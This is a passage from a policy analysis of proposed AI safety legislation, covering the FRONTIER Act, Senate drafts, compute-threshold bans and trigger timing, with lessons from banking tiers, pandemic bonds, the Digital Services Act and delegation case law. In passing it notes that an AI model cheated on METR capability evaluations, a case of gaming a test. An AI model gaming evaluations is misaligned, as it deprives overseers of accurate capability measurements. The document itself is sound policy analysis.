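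Mowshowitz replied that people who circulate a bill are asking for what is in it, and that Anthropic was apparently content to start from terms he would reject even as a compromise. That seems right about negotiation, since the first draft tends to limit what follows. Anthropic said on 20 October that it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

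### Two proposals in the Senate

Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Newsquawk, citing the newsletter Punchbowl, reported that they were close to proposing it when disagreements with Anthropic put their agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to seek injunctions.

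Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that Senate negotiators in September were also debating a broader duty for companies to demonstrate that they take reasonable precautions against harm. The commerce secretary could ask for the proof. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft also included a power to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

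Unlike a tier, this "duty of care" always applies, and what counts as reasonable care rises with the danger, so nobody has to revise a numerical threshold when algorithms improve. But a company can't know in advance exactly what the duty requires, and disputes over whether it did enough may come only after something has gone wrong. A law could combine the two by listing minimum precautions for each tier and using the general duty to cover whatever the list misses.

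Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers could not release such a system without taking part, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

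The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has only one step, which bars developers from selling a model if they refuse to have it tested. The bill sets no pass mark, so a bad result would not by itself block a release. The department would report to Congress, which could then decide what to do. That leaves the hardest decision to elected members, but a legislature that needs a year to act is poorly placed to decide on a model that is ready for release this month.

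### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of the four proposals had become law by early December.

- **FRONTIER Act.** It was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, its main committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, and neither appears to have happened.
- **Anthropic's draft.** It remained a private discussion text under revision, with no sponsor in Congress.
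- **Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft.** On 10 September Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bipartisan bill as early as the following week. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reported in October that senators had left for the election recess without advancing a comprehensive package. The three do not appear to have introduced their bill since.
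- **Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.** It seems not to have moved beyond committee. Hawley has meanwhile turned to liability, and MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* describes his plan to make companies answer for harm done by agents they designed recklessly.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, possibly without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.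 The bill would then have a trigger based on what a developer does with its models, in addition to compute and size.

Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected more regulation. Trahan's preferred version may therefore be unable to become law before 2029.

### Bans above a compute threshold

Every American proposal so far would halt a model only after someone found a reason to, but other proposals would prohibit training above a fixed size from the start. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under the agreement, member countries, led by the United States and China, would allow training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations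 under monitoring and prohibit anything larger.

The prohibition would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. It would have outlawed all 33 models that Epoch AI counted above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, though people could keep using existing systems judged safe. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, proposed a much higher cap in 2025, at 10^27 operations for training. He would also limit the speed at which a system runs to 10^20 operations a second, which would address the compute used to run systems that ordinary training thresholds leave out.

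The main attraction of a ban based on size is that it doesn't depend on capability tests and applies before the model exists. Bengio and colleagues accepted that tests cannot reliably rule out a dangerous ability, and a regulator who waits for a test result may act only after the model has escaped or been stolen.

But the thousandfold difference between the two caps shows how little evidence there is for any particular number. At 10^27, most current systems would probably be legal. At 10^24, countries would have to give up most of the frontier industry, and any benefits larger models would have brought, because of a danger that many experts dispute.

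Fixed bans also weaken over time, as other compute thresholds do. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after three years a legal run of 10^24 operations could do what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today. To address this, the institute's draft also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer. This follows logically, but governments would have to police ideas as well as chips, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry about personal liberty applies much more strongly.

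Enforcement would also have to reach very small sites, because the draft would track any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier worked example, 16 chips would take about 15 days to perform 10^22 operations and four years to reach the ban at 10^24. A cluster of 10,000 chips would pass the ban in just over two days, so inspectors could not wait for companies to report their totals. The draft concedes that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and a country that hid a few thousand chips could gain a great deal from everyone else's restraint.

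### How early a tier has to begin

An escalation tier needs time to take effect, and the capability may keep growing in the meantime. If a capability doubles every D months and a duty takes T months to apply, the capability grows by a factor of

2^(T/D).

To have the duty working when the capability reaches a feared level L, the law has to set the trigger at

L / 2^(T/D).

If capability doubles every four months and the duty takes six months to apply, capability grows about 2.8-fold (2^1.5) before the duty applies. The tier must therefore begin at about 35 percent of the feared level. The table compares this case with slower growth and other delays.

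| Delay before the duty applies | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Where to set the trigger | Growth if it doubles every 7 months | Where to set the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 59% of the level feared | 1.3-fold | 74% |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 35% | 1.8-fold | 55% |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 13% | 3.3-fold | 30% |

If the 40-hour time horizon used earlier as an imagined trigger is the dangerous level, and complying with the duty takes six months, the trigger should be set at about 14 hours. Allowing for measurement error would lower it further. The upper end of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about 2.2 times its central estimate, and an error of that size would bring the trigger down to about 6.5 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours with cheating scored as failure, would exceed that trigger but still be far below 40 hours.

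Such an early trigger will catch many harmless models, so it is better suited to light duties such as testing than to a halt. The calculation is also based on smooth progress, but abilities jump when a developer releases a successor model or improves a model's tools.

A law can avoid some of the delay by requiring the safeguard before release. The developer then has to hold the model back until the safeguard is ready, but can start preparing at any time. A release condition doesn't cover a model the company is using internally, so a tier for internal use still has to begin early.

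The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would apply without the delays built into its framework and verification duties. Suppose the Act became law on 1 July 2027. Large developers would have to publish a framework by 1 July 2028. If Commerce licensed its first verifier that same day, very large developers would have until 1 July 2029 to hire one, and the first six-monthly report might not arrive until the end of 2029. For about two years, the government could therefore halt a model but would have no licensed verifier to warn it that a halt was needed.

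The interval between assessments matters more than notice periods. If capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 2 percent during the 72 hours an evaluator has to report an imminent risk, but 2.8-fold during the six months between reviews. The FRONTIER Act's supplementary reports, due within seven days of a verifier's new conclusion, would help only if the verifier kept monitoring the developer between reviews.

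### The designs compared

| Proposal | Trigger for the top step | Who decides | Top measure | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce, with court review of final orders | Suspension of development, release or internal use | Expires after 45 or 90 days, or when the stated conditions are met |
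| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk at the same level, from three listed causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspension of the model | Depends on the court's order |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz draft | A model found unsafe | Federal government, with the commerce secretary able to demand proof of care | Blocking the model | None reported |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 training operations | Department of Energy runs the tests | No release without taking part in them | Programme ends after seven years unless renewed |
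| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft | More than 10^24 training operations | Fixed in the treaty | Ban on training | Countries agree that larger systems can be built safely |

The government must renew the expiring orders to keep them in force, whereas the treaty's ban stays until those who want to train large models get it lifted. An expiring order suits a danger that a developer can fix in weeks, such as a missing safeguard. It works poorly for a lasting danger, because the Secretary would have to prove an imminent catastrophe again every 90 days, and the evidence would weaken the longer the order prevented one.

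## How have automatic legal triggers worked in other fields?

American banking law has used escalation tiers since the early 1990s, and a financial crisis has tested them. The World Bank's pandemic bonds and the EU's rules for the largest online platforms have shorter records, but they show what happens when a trigger requires proof of several things at once or depends on companies' self-reported numbers.

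### Five tiers for American banks

After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, critics blamed regulators for letting failing institutions stay open while losses to the federal deposit insurance fund grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take stronger action as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly what the owners would have left if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. A bank with assets of $100 million and debts of $95 million has capital equal to 5 percent of its assets.

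The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the system after the 2008 financial crisis. The table lists the thresholds in GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) and the main measures the law attaches to each tier. Risk-weighted ratios count riskier assets more heavily, and Tier 1 capital is the kind that absorbs losses best.

| Tier | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, share of all assets | What follows |
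|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | The bank must file a plan to restore its capital and limit its growth |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must go further, for example by forcing a share sale or merger, or replacing managers |
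| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less, whatever the other ratios | | | The regulator must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank drops to a lower tier if it misses just one ratio. A bank with 9 percent total capital and 6 percent Tier 1 capital is still undercapitalised if its remaining ratio is 3.5 percent. Regulators can also downgrade a bank for unsafe practices, after notice and a chance for a hearing.

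Congress defined many of the capital thresholds for banks in words and left regulators to set the numbers. The U.S. Code defines a significantly undercapitalised bank as one "significantly below the required minimum level" on any relevant measure. Regulators could therefore have adjusted most thresholds without a new statute, but GAO found in 2011 that they had not changed them since 1992.

### What the tiers did in the crisis

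Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the lowest three tiers. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. Another 46 dissolved with little or no loss to the fund, 223 were still in trouble when the period ended, and only 30 were open and in reasonable health.

The 2 percent closure rule is meant to shut a bank while it still has some capital, so closures should have cost the fund very little if the reported capital had been accurate. Instead, the median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1 percent at the 25 banks that failed without entering the tiers. After adjusting for differences in the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower for banks that had gone through the process, a difference that was not statistically significant.

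The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it cannot show how many banks the system saved. Officials at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, told GAO that banks hold extra capital to avoid falling into the tiers, and that the 90 days' notice brings higher bids for a failed bank. State regulators also found it easier to close a bank when federal law required it, because they often faced pressure to wait.

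Capital was a late signal because a bank's loans go bad before it records the losses. In early 2006, bad loans made up 0.7 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 0.5 percent at healthy ones. By early 2008, well before most of the failures, the figures were 4.5 and 1.3 percent. Once a bank's capital fell too low, little time remained. Nearly half the banks that went through the process and failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, and 40 percent had skipped the first of the three lowest tiers.

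Regulators usually knew a bank was in trouble well before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, more than four-fifths had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, typically for 631 days. Regulators could have used their ordinary powers in that time, but often didn't. Among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half had received no enforcement action until the last 180 days. Regulators acted sooner as the crisis went on, and that share fell to about 22 percent for later failures.

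Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a joint review with two other inspectors general, found that regulators had implemented the process appropriately but that its capital-based design had limits. This is consistent with GAO's findings, since regulators mostly did what the triggers required and did much less where they had a choice. Before Congress passed the 1991 law, GAO's *Bank Supervision* recommended a "tripwire system" tied to unsafe practices, because it found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. Congress added standards for management and asset quality, but in 1994 it gave regulators wide discretion over enforcing them. The FDIC used that power as an escalation tool only three times between January 2018 and early 2024.

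### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 without entering the lower tiers. The Congressional Research Service's *Banks’ Unrealized Losses, Part 2* (2023) notes that the bank qualified as well capitalised in 2022. Its customers were mostly technology companies and their investors, and it had put their deposits into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion, almost a quarter of all deposits, on 9 March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Requests for another $100 billion followed the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank.

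The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision of the bank put the holding company's core capital ratio at 12.1 percent at the end of 2022. Counting losses on the bonds the company was willing to sell would have lowered the ratio to 10.4 percent, still far above the required minimum. Neither figure included about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds the company meant to hold to maturity, an amount nearly equal to its equity. How strong its capital looked therefore depended on an accounting choice, much as GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating.

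A trigger tied to liquidity, the ability to raise cash quickly, would have alerted regulators almost a year earlier. Rules from before 2019 would have required the firm to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. It would have fallen short at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, and in September 2022 it held 73 percent of the required amount. The firm might have managed its money differently had the rule applied. Even meeting the rule might not have saved it, since the February shortfall was about $14 billion and customers tried to withdraw three times that in a day.

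The Federal Reserve found that raising the size threshold for stricter oversight from $50 billion to $100 billion delayed heightened supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and passed the new threshold in June 2021, but because of long transition periods, its first official stress test was not due until 2024.

Supervisors had noticed many of the weaknesses. The firm had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* shows that a June 2022 staff report listed it among the banks with the highest unrealised losses relative to capital. Supervisors still kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus, and spent more than seven months on an informal enforcement action they never delivered.

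GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concluded that the Federal Reserve's procedures lacked measurable criteria for escalation, and asked Congress to add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest-rate risk and poor management. Federal Reserve officials defended their discretion as a way to adapt to each bank. FDIC officials saw merit in new triggers but warned that the causes of past crises might not matter in the next one, a fair objection to any fixed list. GAO reports that Congress had not acted by February 2026 and that the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its procedures in August.

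The FDIC made a more modest change in August 2023. If a serious concern is still open at the end of an examination cycle, examiners must consider an enforcement action and justify in writing any decision against one. The rule would have required them to consider enforcement in 2019 at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC took enforcement action the day before Signature closed.

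### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017 to bring in private money for poor countries facing an outbreak. Donors funded high interest payments to investors, who would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met the conditions in the contract. Related insurance contracts brought the total cover to $425 million, but at most about $196 million of that was available for a coronavirus.

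An outside modelling firm, AIR Worldwide, used official case and death counts to check whether the conditions had been met. No official could release the money early. A coronavirus outbreak had to meet all the main conditions below, which are listed with the dates Covid-19 met them.

| Condition | When Covid-19 met it |
|---|---|
| At least 250 deaths in countries eligible for World Bank loans | About 1 February 2020, in China |
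| At least 20 deaths in a second such country | Late February, in Iran |
| Twelve weeks since the outbreak began | Late March |
| Case numbers still growing, by a statistical test | 31 March, as AIR Worldwide confirmed in mid-April |

By the end of February the outbreak had met the trigger's conditions for size and spread, but the waiting period delayed the payout for almost another month. The World Health Organization had declared an emergency on 30 January and had counted about 36,000 deaths by 31 March.

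The bonds paid the full amount available for a coronavirus. The facility divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and finished the transfers by the end of September. World Bank management had announced up to $12 billion in support on 3 March, before the contract allowed a payout calculation.

The condition on a second country had already kept the bonds from paying during the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. The outbreak killed more than 2,200 people, but fewer than 20 of them died outside the country. The facility also had a smaller cash fund that officials could release at their discretion, and around $60 million from it went to fighting the outbreak.

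Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in 2019 that the bank's pandemic bond scheme served investors better than it served countries at risk. The payments alone don't quite support this, since bondholders received about $25 million a year in interest above the market rate, or $75 million over three years, and lost about $132 million because of Covid-19. Investors probably would have demanded more interest if the payout conditions had been looser. But money is worth much more early in an epidemic, and each extra proof required delayed the payment. In 2020, the World Bank dropped its plans for a second issue.

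### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They must assess each year the risks their services pose to society, reduce those risks, pay for an independent audit, and give researchers access to data. The European Commission supervises them directly and can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover.

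Every online platform except the smallest has to publish its number of EU users at least once every six months, even if it is far below the threshold of 45 million. The strict duties begin four months after the Commission designates a service, and they end if the service stays below the threshold for a year. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023. It can use evidence other than the company's own count, and did so in December 2023 when it designated Pornhub, whose owner had reported 33 million users. In 2025 it removed Stripchat, another pornography site, from the list of designated services.

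Nobody has settled how to count a user, because the Commission has not adopted the detailed method that the Act allows. Zalando, a German online shop, had reported 83 million users but argued that only those who bought from other sellers on its site should count, which would have put it at about 31 million. The EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own goods. In November 2025 the court also dismissed Amazon's challenge to its own designation. In a case that Meta and TikTok brought about the fees that designated companies pay, the court annulled the fee decisions because the Commission had put its counting method in the wrong kind of legal act, but it left the fees in place while the Commission corrected this. Telegram reported 41 million users in early 2024. A figure just under the threshold gives the Commission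 a reason to check, but it does not prove misreporting, as the banks that bunched below thresholds showed.

The trigger measures reach, which is a poor measure of how harmful a service is, and it lags when a service grows quickly. Temu, a Chinese shopping app, entered the EU market in spring 2023. By the time its strict duties began, around the end of September 2024, it had reported about 75 million users. ChatGPT's search feature grew faster still. OpenAI reported about 41 million EU users for the six months to March 2025 and 120 million for the next six. At the start of 2026, the Commission was still examining whether to designate it.

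In at least one case the duties clearly changed a company's behavior. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission opened proceedings that month, TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and by August TikTok had made a binding commitment to withdraw them. The case against X (formerly Twitter) took almost two years to reach its first fine, €120 million in December 2025. It is much harder to establish whether the large platforms are safer overall, because no comparable group of platforms was exempt from the duties.

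### Lessons for AI triggers

The Digital Services Act's reporting rule is probably the most useful of several features in these designs that would transfer easily to AI. The EU AI Act requires no notification from developers below its threshold, so when a developer hasn't notified, it is hard to tell whether it is below the threshold or breaking the rule. If every developer training with more than, say, 10^24 operations had to publish its total, outsiders could see who was close to the threshold and question doubtful figures.

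The FDIC's rule on unresolved findings also does not depend on a theory of danger. An AI law could similarly move a developer to the next tier if a weakness is still open at the next review, unless an official explains in writing why it should not. This would help close the FRONTIER Act's gap between a verifier's warning and an emergency order. It would also discourage waiting for more evidence, which did as much harm at Silicon Valley Bank as the choice of ratio.

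The number of conditions a trigger requires also matters. One bad ratio is enough to trigger prompt corrective action, while the bonds required every condition to be met. Suppose a law uses four independent tests. Each detects a real danger in time 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. Requiring all four would catch only 41 percent of real dangers (0.8^4) but would almost never give a false alarm. Requiring any one would catch 99.8 percent, with false alarms in about 19 percent of safe cases. Real tests overlap, so the gap would be narrower. A reporting duty should still require only one condition, not the three in California's deception category, but a halt can reasonably require more.

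The capital ratio has no settled equivalent in AI. It compares a bank's capital with its exposure, so a bank can return to a higher tier by raising more capital. Compute thresholds and capability tests measure only exposure. An AI equivalent would have to compare a model's dangerous abilities with the strength of its safeguards, and there is no accepted way to measure both on one scale. Banks also file quarterly accounts under common rules, and GAO could test its early-warning indicators against 295 bank failures. AI has no such record, so a legislature would choose the trigger levels largely by judgement.

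Compute is an early but loose indicator of danger, whereas bank capital is closely tied to failure but changes late. Banking regulators can therefore look for earlier indicators, while AI regulators mostly need ones more closely tied to danger. The Digital Services Act's count of public users would be worse than either measure for a model that only its developer's staff use, because there would be no public users to count.

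Regulators may also have less time to act on AI than on banks. The failed banks had typically been on a watch list for 631 days. An AI capability that doubled every four months would grow about 36-fold in that period, and about 1.7-fold in the 90 days that regulators have to close a bank. A bank run can take less time than either period, but a regulator can still close the failing bank, sell it and pay its insured depositors. Closing an AI developer would not recover model weights that someone had already copied.

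## May a law make duties depend on a later finding?

When a legislature makes a duty depend on a later finding, it leaves that finding to another person or body. Usually that person or body only determines a fact, such as how many operations a training run used, but sometimes it also chooses the threshold, as American regulators did for most of the banks' capital tiers. A company subject to such a law can argue in court that the legislature gave away a decision it had to make itself. American courts have rejected most of these arguments, and EU courts accept delegation within stated limits. Both sets of courts are stricter when the decision goes to a private body.

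### The American cases on delegation

In 1890 Congress let sugar, coffee, tea and some other goods into the country free of duty. It also told the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose taxes on American exports he found unequal and unreasonable, and it listed the duties that would then apply. Importers objected that Congress had handed over its power to tax. In Field v. Clark (1892) the Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had written both the duty and the condition, and the President only declared that the condition existed. Lawyers call this contingent legislation, and a compute trigger has the same structure.

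*J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928) went further because the President also chose the tariff rate. A 1922 law told him to adjust tariffs, within limits, to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and he raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide him. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) restates the test as requiring Congress to make clear the general policy an agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority.

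The test is easy to pass. The Court has used it to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. The 2025 case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications companies but set no rate, and the FCC relied on a private company to help calculate one. Weil's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025) explains that a lower court had found the delegations to the FCC and the company unconstitutional in combination, even if each was lawful alone. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, holding that the statute limited the FCC enough because it let the agency collect only what was "sufficient" for the subsidies.

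After that ruling, a federal AI law probably doesn't need to include a compute threshold. Congress could tell an agency to cover models that could contribute to a defined catastrophe, which would give the agency more guidance than the word "sufficient" gave the FCC.

These cases limit Congress, and each state's constitution has its own rules. In Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), New York's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a public health council had written under a very general statute, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. The RAISE Act is less vulnerable to such a challenge because it expressly lets the state's new AI office add reporting and publication requirements. If the office tried to use that power to require safeguards, a developer would have a good argument that it had exceeded its authority.

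### When an agency defines "frontier model"

Even if Congress was free to give an agency a power, the agency can lose in court if a judge finds that Congress never gave it. Until 2024, federal courts followed the Chevron rule and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo ended that rule, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means and give the agency's view weight only as far as it persuades them.

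The Institute for Law & AI's paper illustrates the change with electric motors. A federal law regulates "small electric motors", which the Department of Energy defined in 2010 as motors between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. A court hearing the same case today would probably choose the better of the two definitions itself.

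Suppose Congress covered every model "as capable as" one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, which is close to the wording of an early version of SB 1047. If an agency announced that 2 × 10^25 operations was enough to match that capability in 2027, developers could argue that Congress had not authorised it to set a number. The agency would win much more easily if the statute told it to set a number each year.

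Express authority may still be too narrow. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. The institute's paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that lets an agency define the "technical conditions" for covered models. Ten years later, a new kind of system needs very little compute, so the agency switches to a capability test. A sceptical court might hold that Congress had not clearly approved such a large change.

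That makes it riskier for an agency to change the measure than to change the number. Agencies sometimes have to do both. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. The Clinton administration raised the number repeatedly as ordinary computers got faster, until the measure became useless and the controls were ineffective for several years. An AI statute could reduce the problem by listing the measures an agency may use, such as compute, spending and the results of named kinds of test, and letting the agency replace one with another.

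A very broad authorisation can be challenged on the opposite ground, that Congress decided nothing. This looks like the smaller risk since the 2025 ruling. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests that the Court kept its lenient test because the major questions doctrine and the end of Chevron already address the majority's worries about delegation. Developers are therefore more likely to win by arguing that an agency exceeded its authority under the statute than by challenging the statute itself.

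### Giving the decision to a private body

Carter v. Carter Coal (1936) is the leading case against letting private parties decide what the law requires of others. Congress had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court struck this down, mainly because the people given this power had interests opposed to those of the people they controlled.

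Private bodies can still take part in these decisions. In Currin v. Wallace (1939), the Court upheld a law under which the government could require tobacco inspections at a market only if two-thirds of the growers who voted agreed. Congress had written the inspection requirement, and the vote was a condition for applying it. A year later the Court approved a scheme in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices, because a federal commission could reject or change the proposals.

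The Court accepted the FCC's use of a private company for a similar reason. According to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al*, the FCC kept ultimate authority over the company. The FCC did not have to use that authority very actively, since under its rules the company's projections count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

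A law could therefore safely use a paid verifier if the verifier reported to an agency that could overrule it. California's verifiers and auditors don't raise this problem because neither can declare that a model has met a trigger. The licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act mostly assess and report, and the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to order a halt to a model.

Conflicts of interest are a separate weakness. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a law that gave Amtrak, the passenger railway, a share in writing punctuality standards. If Amtrak's trains missed those standards, the freight railways whose tracks they used could be investigated. The court held that a self-interested company could not regulate its competitors. An evaluator that also sells services to a rival of the developer it evaluates would face a similar objection.

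### Fair warning and a hearing

The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a law to give fair warning of what it demands. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a crime involved a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and then guess how dangerous it was. The Court saw no such problem in laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did.

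A capability trigger can depend on a prediction or on something that has already happened. A duty that begins when a model "could enable catastrophic harm" requires its developer to imagine future users, tools and attacks, whereas a duty that begins when novices using the model perform 20% better on a specified laboratory task depends on an observed result. Courts also accept vaguer wording in business regulation, because companies can get legal advice and ask the regulator what a rule means, but they are stricter when a violation can lead to prison.

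A law can avoid most of the difficulty by starting the duty only when an authority tells the developer that its model is covered. The EU does this for models that the Commission designates. The FRONTIER Act's prison terms are for wilfully defying an emergency order, which tells the developer what to stop doing. Prison terms would be much harder to defend if a developer had to work out for itself when its model had become too dangerous.

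Due process can also require a hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver had to hear individual landowners before charging them for paving a street. In 1915 it held that Colorado could raise the taxable value of all property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing each owner, because the change applied to everyone. By that reasoning, an agency that lowers a compute threshold for the whole industry does not have to give each developer a hearing, though it normally has to invite public comment. An agency that finds a particular model dangerous generally has to hear its developer, but in an emergency it can hold the hearing afterwards.

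### Delegated acts and the Meroni doctrine

The EU sets a similar limit in its treaties. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law authorise the Commission to supplement or amend that law's "non-essential elements". The law itself must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power and settle the essential elements. According to the Court of Justice, those include any rule that requires a political choice.

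The AI Act's compute threshold probably counts as non-essential. It only creates a presumption, so the Commission can change the number without changing what Parliament and the Council decided about which models belong in the class. If the Commission set the number so low that it covered hundreds of ordinary models, the change would be easier to challenge, because exceeding the threshold would no longer indicate that a model belongs in that class.

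The method of counting causes more trouble. The General Court, the EU's lower court, annulled the fee decisions against Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act because of how users were counted. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), the counting method was an "essential and indispensable element" of the fee, so it belonged in a delegated act and not in the decisions addressed to each company.

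The Commission's rules for counting training compute appear only in its guidelines. If a model passes 10^25 operations solely because the guidelines include the compute used to generate synthetic data, its provider could cite the fee judgment and argue that a rule this decisive needed a delegated act.

A later judgment weakens that argument. Stripchat's owner had reported about 31 million users, after deducting 49 percent for visitors who looked at one page and left. The Commission rejected the deduction and designated the site using a figure of about 62 million. In October 2026 the General Court upheld the decision, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026), and held that a threshold without an official counting method does not breach legal certainty. The Commission may reject a company's method if it gives sufficient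 reasons. The owner later recalculated its users at about 37 million, below the threshold, but the court would not consider a figure the Commission did not have when it made its decision.

The Meroni doctrine limits delegation to bodies outside the EU's main institutions. It comes from a 1958 case in which the authority running the European Coal and Steel Community had let two bodies formed under Belgian private law run a scrap-metal subsidy scheme. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that it can supervise, but not wide discretion to make policy. In 2014 the court upheld an EU agency's power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall), because the law set precise conditions and courts could review each ban.

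The AI Act's scientific panel fits within these limits because it only advises. Private certification firms already check some high-risk AI systems against requirements set in the Act. A private body that decided whether a model posed systemic risk would have much more discretion.

### TikTok's attempt to rebut a presumption

The closest precedent for challenging the 10^25 presumption is ByteDance v Commission, about TikTok's status under the Digital Markets Act. That act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", and it presumes that a company is one if it passes three tests:

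- a market value of at least €75 billion, or EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, with the service available in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- that many users in each of the last three years

ByteDance, TikTok's owner, met all three gatekeeper thresholds in 2023. Its EU turnover was too low, but its market value was high enough to meet the financial threshold, and TikTok had 125 million EU users. ByteDance argued that it was not really a gatekeeper, since most of its value came from China and TikTok's users also used other social networks. The Commission rejected this argument without a full investigation.

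The General Court (2024) sided with the Commission. The company bears the burden of proof and must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, so raising doubts is not enough. The court allowed non-numerical evidence as long as it relates directly to the thresholds, but excluded arguments about economic efficiency.

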